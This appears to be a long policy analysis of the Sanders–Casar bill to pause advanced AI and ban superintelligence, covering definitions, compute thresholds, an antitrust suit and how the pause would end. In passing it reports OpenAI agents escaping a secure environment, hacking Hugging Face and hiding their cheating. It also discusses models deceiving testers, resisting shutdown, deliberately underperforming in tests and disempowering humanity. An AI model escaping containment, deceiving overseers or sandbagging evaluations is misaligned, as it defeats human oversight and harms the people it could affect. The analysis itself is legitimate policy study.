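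Amodei and Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar published the bill text. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that both men asked governments for controls to keep the technology from becoming too powerful to rein in. They also wanted to prevent any one company or country from concentrating that power. Amodei made more specific requests than Altman, asking for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing.

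These proposals are much weaker than a ban on superintelligence, but the US government rejected even the general idea behind them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global institutions. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the companies were right to say that preventing disaster could not be left to them.

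Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A company that asks for common testing standards will usually offer to help write them, and may end up with standards it already meets. Its leaders could still be sincere about the danger. Whether the companies accept rules they did not write would be a better test of their motives than what they say in speeches.

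### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the leaders' public replies to Amodei were an illegal agreement among competitors to slow down, which would leave subscribers with a worse product for their money. They trace the agreement to the July statement by AI company employees, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

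Agreements between rivals can violate American antitrust law even when the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price because competition would make buildings unsafe. A company that slows down on its own has made no such agreement. The plaintiffs accept this distinction and say they don't object to each company deciding for itself to slow down.

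Their evidence of an agreement looks weak, at least as Huamani describes it. Four executives endorsed an idea in public on the same day, but that is not a commitment to delay particular models for a set time, and the court would have to decide whether it counts as an agreement at all. But Amodei himself had seen the legal danger and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the labs could discuss safety together. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against detailed talks about a joint pause, which is roughly what the 2023 letter had asked the labs to arrange.

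The plaintiffs also said they did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This matters for the Sanders and Casar bill because US courts have long protected competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Once Congress passes a law, each company has to obey it. A statute could therefore require the same pause that the companies might be breaking the law by agreeing on privately.

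### What a binding law changes for a company that will not stop alone

In S. 4214, Sanders quoted Hassabis as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. If these statements are sincere, each man would pause or slow down if his rivals did, but neither wants to go first, which adds to the difficulty posed by legal risk.

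A simplified example with two labs shows what a law could add. Suppose each lab gives a score of 3 to both stopping, 2 to both racing, and 0 to stopping while its rival races ahead. The result then depends on how much it values racing alone while the rival has stopped:

- **If racing alone is worth 2.5**, the lab prefers to stop when its rival stops (3 against 2.5) and to race when its rival races (2 against 0). It needs only reliable assurance about the other lab, which a verified agreement could provide.
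- **If racing alone is worth 4**, the lab does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0). Assurance is then useless, or worse than useless, because a rival that has stopped makes racing more attractive. A penalty worth more than 2 points would make stopping the better choice in either case.

Hassabis's and Amodei's statements fit the case in which racing alone is worth 2.5. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the two men would act on those statements, and a newcomer with less to lose might value racing alone at 4. A law with inspections and severe penalties can work in both cases if the government detects violations. The penalties in the September 3 summary, prison and the "corporate death penalty," are presumably meant to outweigh almost anything a company could gain by cheating.

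A law would also take the decision away from the people with the most to lose by stopping. A chief executive who pauses voluntarily has to explain to investors why a competitor is taking the company's customers, and may be replaced by someone who resumes the work. The chief executive would have much less to explain if every American company were under the same order.

Companies sometimes pause work on their own. Fortune reported in a headline of 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The sponsors therefore overstated their case if they meant that no lab would ever halt anything by itself. But a company that pauses after an accident can resume when it judges the problem fixed, whereas the bill text would make it wait for the department's rules.

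A federal law meets only part of the executives' condition, because both men also wanted other countries to slow down. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Labs mainly worried about American rivals would have no reason to keep racing under the bill, but labs mainly worried about China still would.

### How strong is the evidence of influence?

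By September 2026, many people had suggested ways to restrain AI, so a similar idea in an older document does not prove that the sponsors took it from there. The best evidence is a source that the sponsors name. Shared wording is weaker evidence, especially if the words are common. A similar idea alone is the weakest, because two people worried about the same danger may well think of the same remedy.

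| Earlier proposal | Grade of evidence | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Named by the sponsors | Quoted in the September 3 release as promises the bill would enforce |
| 2023 pause letter and 2025 statement | Named by Sanders, for an earlier bill | Quoted in the findings of S. 4214, absent from the September 3 release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Shared wording | Both bills regulate "advanced" AI systems, defined by training compute, and both use the term "artificial superintelligence" |
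| Data Center Moratorium Act | Resemblance, with the same Senate sponsor | Review before release and export controls |
| Draft treaties against superintelligence | Resemblance | Similar goal of an international prohibition |

The influence of the institute's appeals is the hardest to judge. Sanders clearly knew both, and his September proposal combines a pause with a prohibition, as if he had put the two requests together. But he and Casar did not cite the appeals when announcing it, and they made the ban permanent, whereas the 2025 signatories had allowed for lifting theirs. The appeals probably shaped how Sanders thought about the problem, but there is too little evidence to credit them with particular clauses.

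The shared vocabulary suggests that Sanders and Casar may have drawn on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The summary they released on 3 September also, like the older bill, measures superintelligence by "cognitive performance" relative to humans. But professional drafters in the same Senate office help to write most Senate bills, so a phrase can pass from one to another without the sponsors discussing it. The overlap is small compared with Blackburn's reuse of nearly the whole testing programme. Sanders and Casar chose a different department, a lower compute threshold and a ban instead of a study.

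S. 4214 deserves a higher grade than it gets, because the grades reflect only what the documents have in common, not who wrote them. Sanders had little need to cite his own bill from six months earlier, and his September proposal's demand for federal approval before release very probably came from it. The draft treaties have no such personal connection to the proposal, and an international ban is an obvious thing to want if one country's ban might fail. Amodei's essay came out nine days after the September 3 summary, so it cannot have influenced the summary, but the sponsors had time to consider it before they published the bill text.

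## How do the definitions of superintelligence differ, and would the bill's cover AI already in use?

The bill's main definition of superintelligence probably does not cover the AI products on sale in late 2026, though that depends on which humans a court would compare them with. Its separate ban on precursor characteristics very likely does cover some of them, if a court reads it literally. The bill is further along than the first press coverage suggested. Del Schlangen's 19 November article in Reason links to an official copy numbered S. 5493, so Sanders has formally introduced it in the Senate.

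Politicians use the word "superintelligence" loosely. According to Roll Call, Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. So he may have meant AI in general when he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

### Four definitions

All four definitions below compare a machine with people, but they require different levels of ability.

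| Proposal | Wording | Is matching humans enough? | Must the AI act on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement, context paragraph | "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | No | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, in Congress Docket's summary | "long-term autonomous operation" and "superhuman cognitive performance" | Apparently not | Yes |
| September 3 summary | "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Yes | No |
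| Bill text, in Stan's paraphrase | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | No | No |

The 2025 statement's definition is the hardest to meet. "All humans" includes the best specialist in every field, and "significantly" requires a clear margin over that person. A system that outperformed every living mathematician but wrote worse novels than a good novelist might not qualify, depending on how many exceptions "essentially all" allows.

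In the September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar lowered the threshold for superintelligence. They dropped "significantly", compared the system with an unspecified human standard instead of with everyone, and included systems that only match that standard. They also cut the range of tasks from nearly everything to "a broad range". The summary's definition would therefore have permanently banned AGI under the name of superintelligence.

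Their press release of the same day instead describes outlawing systems that "surpass human intelligence", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. Like the release, the bill text requires a system to beat human performance. The system must do so in "most" domains or tasks, which is a stricter test than "a broad range". Thirty very different tasks out of a hundred would be a broad range, but not most of them.

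News reports differ slightly on the bill's wording. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", omitting the word "most". Stan's version is fuller and probably closer to the bill's text.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, at least in Congress Docket's unofficial summary, is the only one that requires the AI to operate by itself for long periods. Sanders has a similar worry, and asked in his interview with Cappelletti whether people want an AI that "could act independently of human control". But the first test in his bill does not mention independence, so it would cover a sufficiently capable system that only answered questions. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition could also be less precise because they wanted officials to study superintelligence, whereas Sanders and Casar's could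 help decide whether someone goes to prison.

### Systems that someone could "easily" modify

The September 3 summary also covers any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. Developers often train a model to refuse certain requests, and someone with a copy of the model can sometimes undo that with a little more training. People can also make a model more capable without changing it, by giving it a web browser, a memory or other models to work with.

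Without this phrase, a lab could build a superintelligence, switch off a few functions and claim to have obeyed the law. But the phrase also requires the lab to predict what other people might do to its model. "Easily" could mean an afternoon's work for one expert or a month's work for a team with a thousand chips, and the sponsors did not specify which in the summary. It is unclear whether the bill itself includes the phrase.

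The phrase may well have come from the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, since the two proposals share vocabulary. But Congress Docket only paraphrases the older definition, so confirming direct copying would require finding the same words in the official text of S. 2938.

### The second test: destroying or disempowering humanity

A system can also count as superintelligence under a second test, regardless of its general ability. In the September 3 summary, this test covers AI with "sufficient capabilities" to "plan and execute" humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government. According to both Stan and Cappelletti, the bill text also covers humanity's destruction.

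A system only has to meet one of the two tests, so a fairly narrow AI could be illegal. For example, an AI that was very bad at law, poetry and accounting would not outperform people in most domains, but it might still be able to kill most people by designing a deadly virus, ordering the materials and tricking laboratories into making it.

"Plan and execute" seems to exclude a chatbot that only writes down a plan. It is less clear whether the phrase covers an AI when people do part of the work, such as when a general uses one to organise a coup. It is also debatable whether "capabilities" include money, computers and access to weapons. A model that cannot overthrow a government from a disconnected machine might be able to if it had bank accounts and a million running copies. The sensible reading is that the test covers what a model could do once connected, because otherwise a developer could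 comply just by disconnecting it.

Nobody can safely test for this ability directly. Examiners would have to measure component skills, such as hacking, persuasion, long-range planning and avoiding shutdown, and then judge whether those skills together amount to the full ability, and two competent teams could disagree about the same results.

A British bill uses only this kind of test. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel then introduced it in Parliament, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. The bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". A court applying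 that wording would not need to count the tasks at which a machine beats people, but it would have to decide how much damage is serious and how sure the experts must be that a system could cause it.

### Are the precursor characteristics banned or only monitored?

The bill text defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason, and lists six. Press accounts between them describe five:

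- the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The sponsors have been inconsistent about what would happen to a system with such a trait. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would monitor the most capable systems for dangerous abilities and supervise their removal. But that day's press release, as quoted by Gizmodo, included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill would outlaw. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary that came with the bill text treats self-modification as a warning sign. Casar told reporters on the same day that the bill bans systems with these characteristics.

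Casar's description matches the bill text. Under the provision that Reason describes, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the listed traits, and deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. A court would follow the statute over any summary of it, so the traits are grounds for a ban. The agency might still monitor systems and supervise removals, but a developer whose model had a listed trait would be breaking the law even before the agency acted.

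The provision also covers more conduct than the sponsors' September 3 summary, which lists only developing and deploying. A university that kept a copy of a banned model would possess it, and an investor might be funding one.

Several of the traits have no obvious minimum. "Uplift" usually means the help a person gets from an AI beyond what their other sources would give them. Researchers can measure it by comparing the work of people given the model with that of people given only a search engine. The result depends on whether the people are beginners or experts, and a good chemistry textbook also gives a beginner some help. A chatbot that bluffs in a game of poker has deceived a human, though harmlessly, and a coding agent that edits its own instruction file has arguably modified its own functions.

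Removing an ability may also remove its benefits, because the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses. A model that can explain how a toxin attacks the body can help someone design a treatment or a weapon. A strict rule on weapons uplift might therefore hinder the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for.

### Applying the definitions to Astra

Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested the company's Astra might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the September 3 summary would have covered Astra on the day of its release. The bill text would not cover it on that evidence alone, because an AI that only matches people no longer meets the definition.

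Brockman was describing his own company's product, and a single term like AGI covers a lot of variation. Suppose instead that examiners gave Astra 100 cognitive tasks and compared its work with that of three kinds of people. The numbers here are invented.

| Compared with | Astra does better | About equal | Astra does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| A typical professional in the relevant field | 45 | 20 | 35 |
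| The best person in the relevant field | 15 | 5 | 80 |

Under the 2025 statement, only the last row counts, because the system must outperform all humans. Astra would do so on 15 tasks out of 100, far short of "essentially all". The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would probably exclude Astra too, since "superhuman" normally means better than the best person, and Astra would also need to work by itself for long periods.

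The September 3 summary gives a very different result. Astra matches or beats a typical adult on 85 tasks and a typical professional on 65, and either set is surely a broad range. Someone could even argue that the 20 tasks on which it matches or beats the best people are enough, if they are varied.

Whether the bill would cover Astra depends on which human it is compared with. Astra would be an illegal superintelligence if compared with a typical adult, whom it beats at most tasks, but not if compared with a typical professional, whom it beats at only 45. The earlier "match or exceed" wording would have made it illegal in both cases, so the change in wording affects Astra's legality only if the comparison is with professionals.

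The result could also depend on how examiners divide up the tasks. Programming might count as one task or as fifty, and a model that is much better at programming than at running a meeting would score higher if it counted as fifty. The phrase "domains or tasks" makes this worse, because a system might outperform humans at most tasks but not in most domains.

Evidence about current models is less complete than these invented scores. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason. This suggests that models already do valuable work in a job few people can do. But the estimate is for well-specified tasks, and much professional work consists of deciding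 what the task should be.

The evidence from OpenAI's escaped agents is similarly mixed. They broke into Hugging Face, which most adults could not do, but they conspired poorly, discussing their cheating in messages that people could later read. They were also far from able to disempower humanity, so the second test would not cover them. The breaches of government websites that companies disclosed in September would be a weak case even under the September 3 summary's wording about "undermining" the government, because the summary mentions undermining only as a way of disempowering humanity.

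On this evidence, Astra and its rivals fall well short of superintelligence as the 2025 statement defines it. They come close enough to the bill's definition that a court's choice of comparison could determine whether they meet it. The precursor ban is much easier to apply to them.

### The objection that the bill outlaws present AI

Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would ban the leading companies' current systems, citing the sponsors' own statements. In their September press release for the bill text, they warned that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics, and either one is enough for a ban. Schlangen concedes that people could dispute whether the acceleration METR found counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such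 qualifier. He also objects in principle to banning systems for what they could do before they have done any harm.

The best reply on the wording is that "the process" of AI research means the whole process. A model that writes code for a human research team has automated some of the team's work, but people still choose the questions, check the results and decide what to build next. A court might prefer this narrower reading because a precursor characteristic is supposed to be one that could lead to superintelligence, and ordinary programming help seems too remote from that. METR's estimate fits this reading fairly well, since faster work does not show that human researchers have become unnecessary.

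That reply does not work for hacking, because OpenAI's agents did hack over the summer. Their attempts to hide it suggest that they can also deceive. So Schlangen is probably right about at least some present systems, even if he is wrong about the research clause.

Sanders and Casar could say that they intended this result. They already want to pause work on advanced AI because they consider the leading companies' present systems dangerous. But the precursor ban would continue after the pause ended. Once the new department opened, a company could apply for a charter to build advanced AI, but any model it then built would still be illegal if it could hack or deceive. If nearly every advanced model has one of those abilities, the department may have very little to approve. The sponsors would need to let the department grant exceptions, or accept that the bill permanently bans much more than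 superintelligence.

Schlangen's objection on principle is weaker, because laws often prohibit dangerous things before they hurt anyone. The sponsors compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons, where waiting for harm would be absurd. But the bill has no equivalent of uranium enrichment, which different laboratories can measure with nearly the same result, because no one can measure a model's capacity to deceive that reliably.

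Casar seems to consider AI research the most urgent of these traits. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. Reason notes that the bill uses the term once without defining it. A ban on only recursive self-improvement would avoid the problem with poker-playing chatbots, but it would still have to specify how much help from AI makes a research project self-improving.

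### The objection that a ban on outcomes acts too late

A ban defined by an outcome, such as AI that escapes human control or can destroy humanity, has nearly the opposite fault. A developer may not know that a system meets the definition until the system exists, and by then it may have copied itself or deceived the people testing it. Prosecutors usually act after a crime has been committed, which is acceptable for fraud because a court can order repayment. But a court could do nothing useful after humanity had lost control of its future.

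Such a ban also gives developers little guidance. An engineer planning a training run cannot check in advance whether the resulting model will be able to overthrow a government. A cautious company might stop years too early, and a reckless one could sincerely say it had not expected its model to be so capable. Supporters of a ban therefore need to say which thresholds and early abilities should trigger it.

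The best defence of the bill is that it does not depend on the outcome test alone. The compute threshold applies before training begins, and the precursor ban applies when a model shows a listed ability. The second test refers to a capacity for destruction, so officials could act on test results without waiting for an attack. A general rule against AI that can disempower humanity would also cover cases the drafters did not foresee, such as a very dangerous system trained with little computing power.

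This defence is convincing as long as the earlier triggers work. If Congress deleted the precursor ban in response to Schlangen, the bill would rely much more on the compute threshold and the two definitions of superintelligence. Keeping the ban as written would probably make much of today's most capable AI illegal. A narrower list with measurable limits would reduce both problems, but someone would have to choose those limits.

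### What a workable legal test would need

A statute would first have to set the human standard, which could be a professional with a certain amount of experience in each field. Officials could then recruit such people to do the same tasks as the model. The statute would also need a list of fields, a rule for weighting them, and a margin by which the model must outperform the professionals. Officials would have to keep the test questions secret, since a company could otherwise train its model to give the correct answers or to avoid them.

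A model may also perform worse in a test than it could in use. The testers might give it poor instructions, or a company that wanted to stay below the limit might have trained it to fail. Some models might hold back without being trained to. The law should specify how much effort testers must make, including which tools the model gets and how much extra training they may give it. This would also give "easily modified" a definite meaning. For example, a model would be covered if testers could bring out the banned ability within a fixed number of working days and a fixed computing budget.

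For precursor characteristics, the law would need to separate what a model can do in principle from what it does unprompted. A model that writes a convincing lie for a novelist is much less worrying than one that lies to its developer about having broken into a company. The law could also reasonably attach different consequences to different levels of dangerous ability. It could require the developer to report the first sign of such ability and stop training until officials had examined the model, and reserve the ban and prison terms for a higher level. The September 3 summary, which included supervised removal of dangerous abilities, was closer to this arrangement than the bill text is.

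Officials would also have to test models at intervals during training, because testing only finished models would have the same flaw as an outcome-based ban. Developers would need to know the limits before they started, both for practical reasons and because the Constitution does not allow Congress to punish people under a law too vague to follow.

Even a careful test would need regular revision, because many professionals now use AI in their work and the human standard is changing as a result. If the people in the comparison may use AI too, each new product raises the standard for the next one, and a very powerful system might never count as better than a human. If they must work without it, the law will compare AI with a kind of worker who is becoming harder to find.

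## What would the pause cover, and when would the pause and the ban end?

The bill's pause would stop most work on leading AI models, because it applies to any system trained with at least about half the computing power that outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4. The pause would end once the new department was staffed and had written rules, whether or not anyone had learned to make the models safe. The ban on superintelligence has no end date or conditions for lifting it, so it would last until Congress repealed it.

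According to Stan's account of the bill text and its section-by-section summary, the pause starts immediately and covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, so nobody has to compare a model with people to know whether it applies. The September 3 summary refers only to "advanced AI development" and gives no figure, and some readers thought the pause would be much broader. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, quotes a post on X from that day, with 309,000 views, which claimed that all AI development in the United States would stop. The figure in the later documents shows that this was wrong, because spam filters, programs that read X-rays and most other AI need far less than 10^25 operations.

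### What counts as development?

The figure determines which systems the pause covers, but the law must also specify which activities it stops. Sanders and Casar did not define "development" in the September 3 summary, and neither Stan nor Roll Call reports a definition in the bill text. The ban on precursor characteristics is more explicit. It lists developing, possessing, funding and deploying, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If the pause lists only development, a court would normally assume that Congress intended the difference, and a company could keep the large models it already had.

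| Activity during the pause | Would it have to stop? |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with 10^25 operations or more | Yes |
| Training a new model with fewer operations | No, unless it shows a precursor characteristic |
| Training an existing large model further | Depends on whether the earlier operations count |
| Trying out new methods in small experiments | Probably not |
| Using or selling a finished model | Probably not, unless it shows a precursor characteristic |

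Further training is the hardest case. Suppose a company has a model trained with 5×10^26 operations and wants to use another 9×10^24 to make it a better programmer. If only the new operations count, the company stays just under the limit and can do the same again next month. If the total counts, the work is illegal, but so is even brief tuning of any large model by a university. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts the original training and later modifications together. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act are more lenient towards people who adapt someone else's model, generally giving them the original developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

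Counting the total would fit the sponsors' purpose better. Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies "make these products even more advanced", and further training is one of the main ways to do that. But developers also use further training to correct faults. A company that found its model breaking into other computers would want to train that behaviour out. Under the September 3 summary, the new agency would supervise such repairs, but it would not be working during the pause. Unless the bill exempts safety repairs, a strict reading could prevent a developer from fixing a dangerous model while allowing the model to stay in use.

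According to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, federal approval for deployment would begin after the pause. A company that completed a model the day before the bill became law might therefore be able to release it without review, as long as the model had none of the listed precursor characteristics.

Research would probably continue as well. A lab could design better training methods, test them on models below the threshold and keep buying chips. It might then start a much larger training run when the pause ended than it could have when the pause began. Sanders's data centre bill would limit this by freezing construction, but Congress would have to pass it separately.

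### The threshold in chips and days

Chips rarely work at their maximum speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A reasonable assumption for a chip with a maximum of 10^15 operations per second is that 40 percent of this is useful, or 4×10^14. The calculation is then short:

- In a day of 86,400 seconds, one chip performs about 3.46×10^19 useful operations.
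- Dividing 10^25 by that number gives about 290,000 chip-days.
- A cluster of 10,000 chips would therefore take about 29 days.

At full speed the same cluster would finish in less than 12 days. The time therefore depends on the assumed efficiency, but more on the number of chips. With 100,000 chips, a developer would cross the threshold in about three days, and an inspector who visited once a month could miss the whole run.

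The cost is also lower than one might expect from such a large number. The run takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Staff, failed runs and earlier experiments would add a lot to that. Most university departments could not afford it, but a well-funded start-up could.

### Which models exceed it?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 operations. If that is right, the bill's threshold is lower than the 2023 pause letter's limit, which was GPT-4 itself. A lab could have trained another GPT-4 under the letter but could not under the bill, even though the model would be more than three years out of date.

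| Model | Training operations | Multiple of the threshold | Time on 10,000 chips at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), calculated from its published size and training data | about 3.3×10^24 | 0.33 | 10 days |
| GPT-4 (2023), Epoch AI's estimate | about 2.1×10^25 | 2.1 | 61 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024), Meta's own figure | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8 | 110 days |
| Grok 4 (2025), Epoch AI's estimate | about 5×10^26 | 50 | 4 years |

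Leading developers seldom publish these figures, so estimates for the models of late 2026 are uncertain. The strongest very likely all reach 10^25, since xAI probably used fifty times as much for Grok 4 a year earlier.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold, from 12 developers. The total must be higher now, but an exact count would require data that the companies do not publish. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. By then, a rule written for the most advanced systems would also cover many ordinary ones.

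The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to impose much milder rules. European officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and its developer must notify them, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest the label. The European Commission can also apply it to dangerous models below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology improves. A badly set threshold therefore matters less under the AI Act, where it means some extra paperwork for a European developer, than under the bill, where it could halt a harmless project or let a dangerous one proceed.

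### Why a fixed number weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, a training run of 1.25×10^24 operations could match today's 10^25 after two years, and a run of 1.6×10^23 could match it after four. The cluster of 10,000 chips would finish the smallest run in about 11 hours, compared with 29 days for 10^25 operations.

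This has already happened with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released 21 months after GPT-4. It did better than GPT-4 on many standard tests with roughly a sixth of the estimated training compute, and it would be exempt from the pause.

The eight-month figure may be too pessimistic during a pause. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured improvement appears only in very large training runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. If the pause stopped the large runs, progress below the threshold might also slow. It would probably not stop, and researchers in other countries could keep publishing better methods.

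Using more compute when a model answers questions also weakens the threshold. A model can try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or reason at length before replying. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that for some tasks a developer could save about 90% of the training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. That extra compute doesn't count towards the 10^25 threshold, and neither does the compute used to run many copies at once, as OpenAI did with the more than 1,000 agents that escaped in the summer.

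Drafters still use training compute because it is easier to enforce than a test of ability. A company can estimate it in advance, and large training runs need chips and electricity that are difficult to hide. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all small developers without inspections.

Congress could keep the threshold useful by letting officials lower it, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. The draft international agreement from his institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts at 10^24 and allows later changes. A falling threshold would cover models trained more efficiently, but it would also apply to more universities and small companies each year. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the burden small, but a dangerous system could fall below the threshold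 simply because someone else had built a larger one.

### The exit conditions

The earlier proposals and the bill differ most in what has to happen before work may resume.

| Proposal | What ends it | Who decides | Could it end before anyone knows how to control the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | At least six months pass | The labs, or governments that impose the pause | Yes |
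| 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified | No |
| Data centre moratorium, S. 4214 | Congress passes AI laws, one of which expressly ends the moratorium | Congress | Yes |
| The bill's pause | The new department is staffed and has issued rules | Presumably the department | Yes |
| The bill's ban | Nothing short of repeal | A later Congress | Yes |

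Only the 2025 signatories made the end depend on the state of the science, whereas the bill's pause would end once a government department had issued its rules. Sanders and Casar could reply that the department would put the safety requirements into those rules, and strict rules might keep most companies from resuming even after the pause ended. But a department under different leadership could end the pause by issuing a few weak rules.

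The sponsors have described the condition for ending the pause in several ways. In its 3 September press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the pause would last until a federal regulator "has established safety rules". In their summary from the same day, Sanders and Casar add that the regulator must be "up and running" and have processes for reviewing models. In Stan's account of the later documents, the department must be "fully staffed". That is a stricter condition, because an agency can be up and running with a fifth of its posts empty, and almost no large agency is ever fully staffed. If that phrase is in the statute, someone will need to decide how many employees are enough.

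### What if nobody staffs the department?

The pause could last for years if a president who disliked the department declined to nominate a secretary, or if the Senate refused to confirm one. A company could do nothing about this, however safe its models were. Fortune reports that Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, so a delay in staffing the department is plausible.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had this kind of trouble. Congress created it in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republican senators wanted Congress to weaken the agency first. Writing rules can take just as long. The Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that agencies had taken about four years on average to finish them. An AI company could also sue over the new rules, and it is unclear whether the pause would start again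 if a court struck them down.

The incentives would differ from those in 2010, however, when opponents of the consumer bureau gained from delay because lenders faced less supervision while it had no director. Under the bill, delay would keep the AI industry from doing its most important work. A president who favoured the industry would have a strong reason to staff the department quickly, probably with people who would write lenient rules. The risk of an endless pause is greater under a president who wants to stop AI, who could prolong the pause by doing nothing.

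Sanders and Casar do not appear to have answered this objection in public. They might not mind a long pause, since Sanders argues for the bill by saying that someone driving towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. A deadline would deal with the objection, but its effect would depend on what happened when the deadline passed. If the pause expired after two years, opponents could block the department and wait. If an existing agency had to issue temporary rules instead, neither side could win by obstruction, but the people writing those rules would have less time and expertise.

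### What "permanent" means in a statute

Sanders's office calls the ban permanent in its press release. The September 3 summary does not use the word, but it gives no way for the ban to end. In American law, "permanent" would mean only that the ban has no expiry date and that no official may lift it. A later Congress could still repeal it like any ordinary law, even if the bill forbade repeal.

Repeal would still be difficult. Both chambers would have to agree, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president could veto the bill. A permanent ban therefore gives its defenders a large advantage, because they could block repeal at any one of these stages. But Congress can weaken a law without repealing it. Since 2014, for example, it has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programmes, while keeping marijuana illegal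 under federal law. Congress could similarly leave the superintelligence ban in place and deny the new department money to enforce it.

A prohibition's official length is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Americans put the prohibition of alcohol into the Constitution, which is much harder to change than a statute, but repealed it less than 15 years later. In 1996, a one-year spending law first barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, and Congress has renewed the rule ever since.

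Calling the ban "permanent" also makes the bill look more different from Sanders's data centre moratorium than it is, since Congress would have to pass a new law to end either one. Sanders chose different words because he hopes Congress will end the moratorium and never end the ban, but a later Congress would be free to ignore his intention.

### Is the ban stronger without the 2025 conditions?

Leaving out the conditions makes the ban simpler to enforce. No company could claim that scientists had reached a consensus, and no official would have to decide which scientists to count. The industry would also have less reason to pay for research designed to produce agreement. If Congress had let the department lift the ban once the conditions were met, a secretary friendly to the industry might have declared them met too early.

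But the ban also loses a safeguard, because a later Congress could legalise superintelligence without any evidence that developers could control it. The public would have some say through its representatives, which is a rough substitute for the buy-in that the 2025 signatories wanted, but there is no substitute for the scientific consensus they also wanted. Even if the sponsors had written both conditions into the bill, a later Congress could have removed them, but its members would at least have had to vote openly to drop a safety test.

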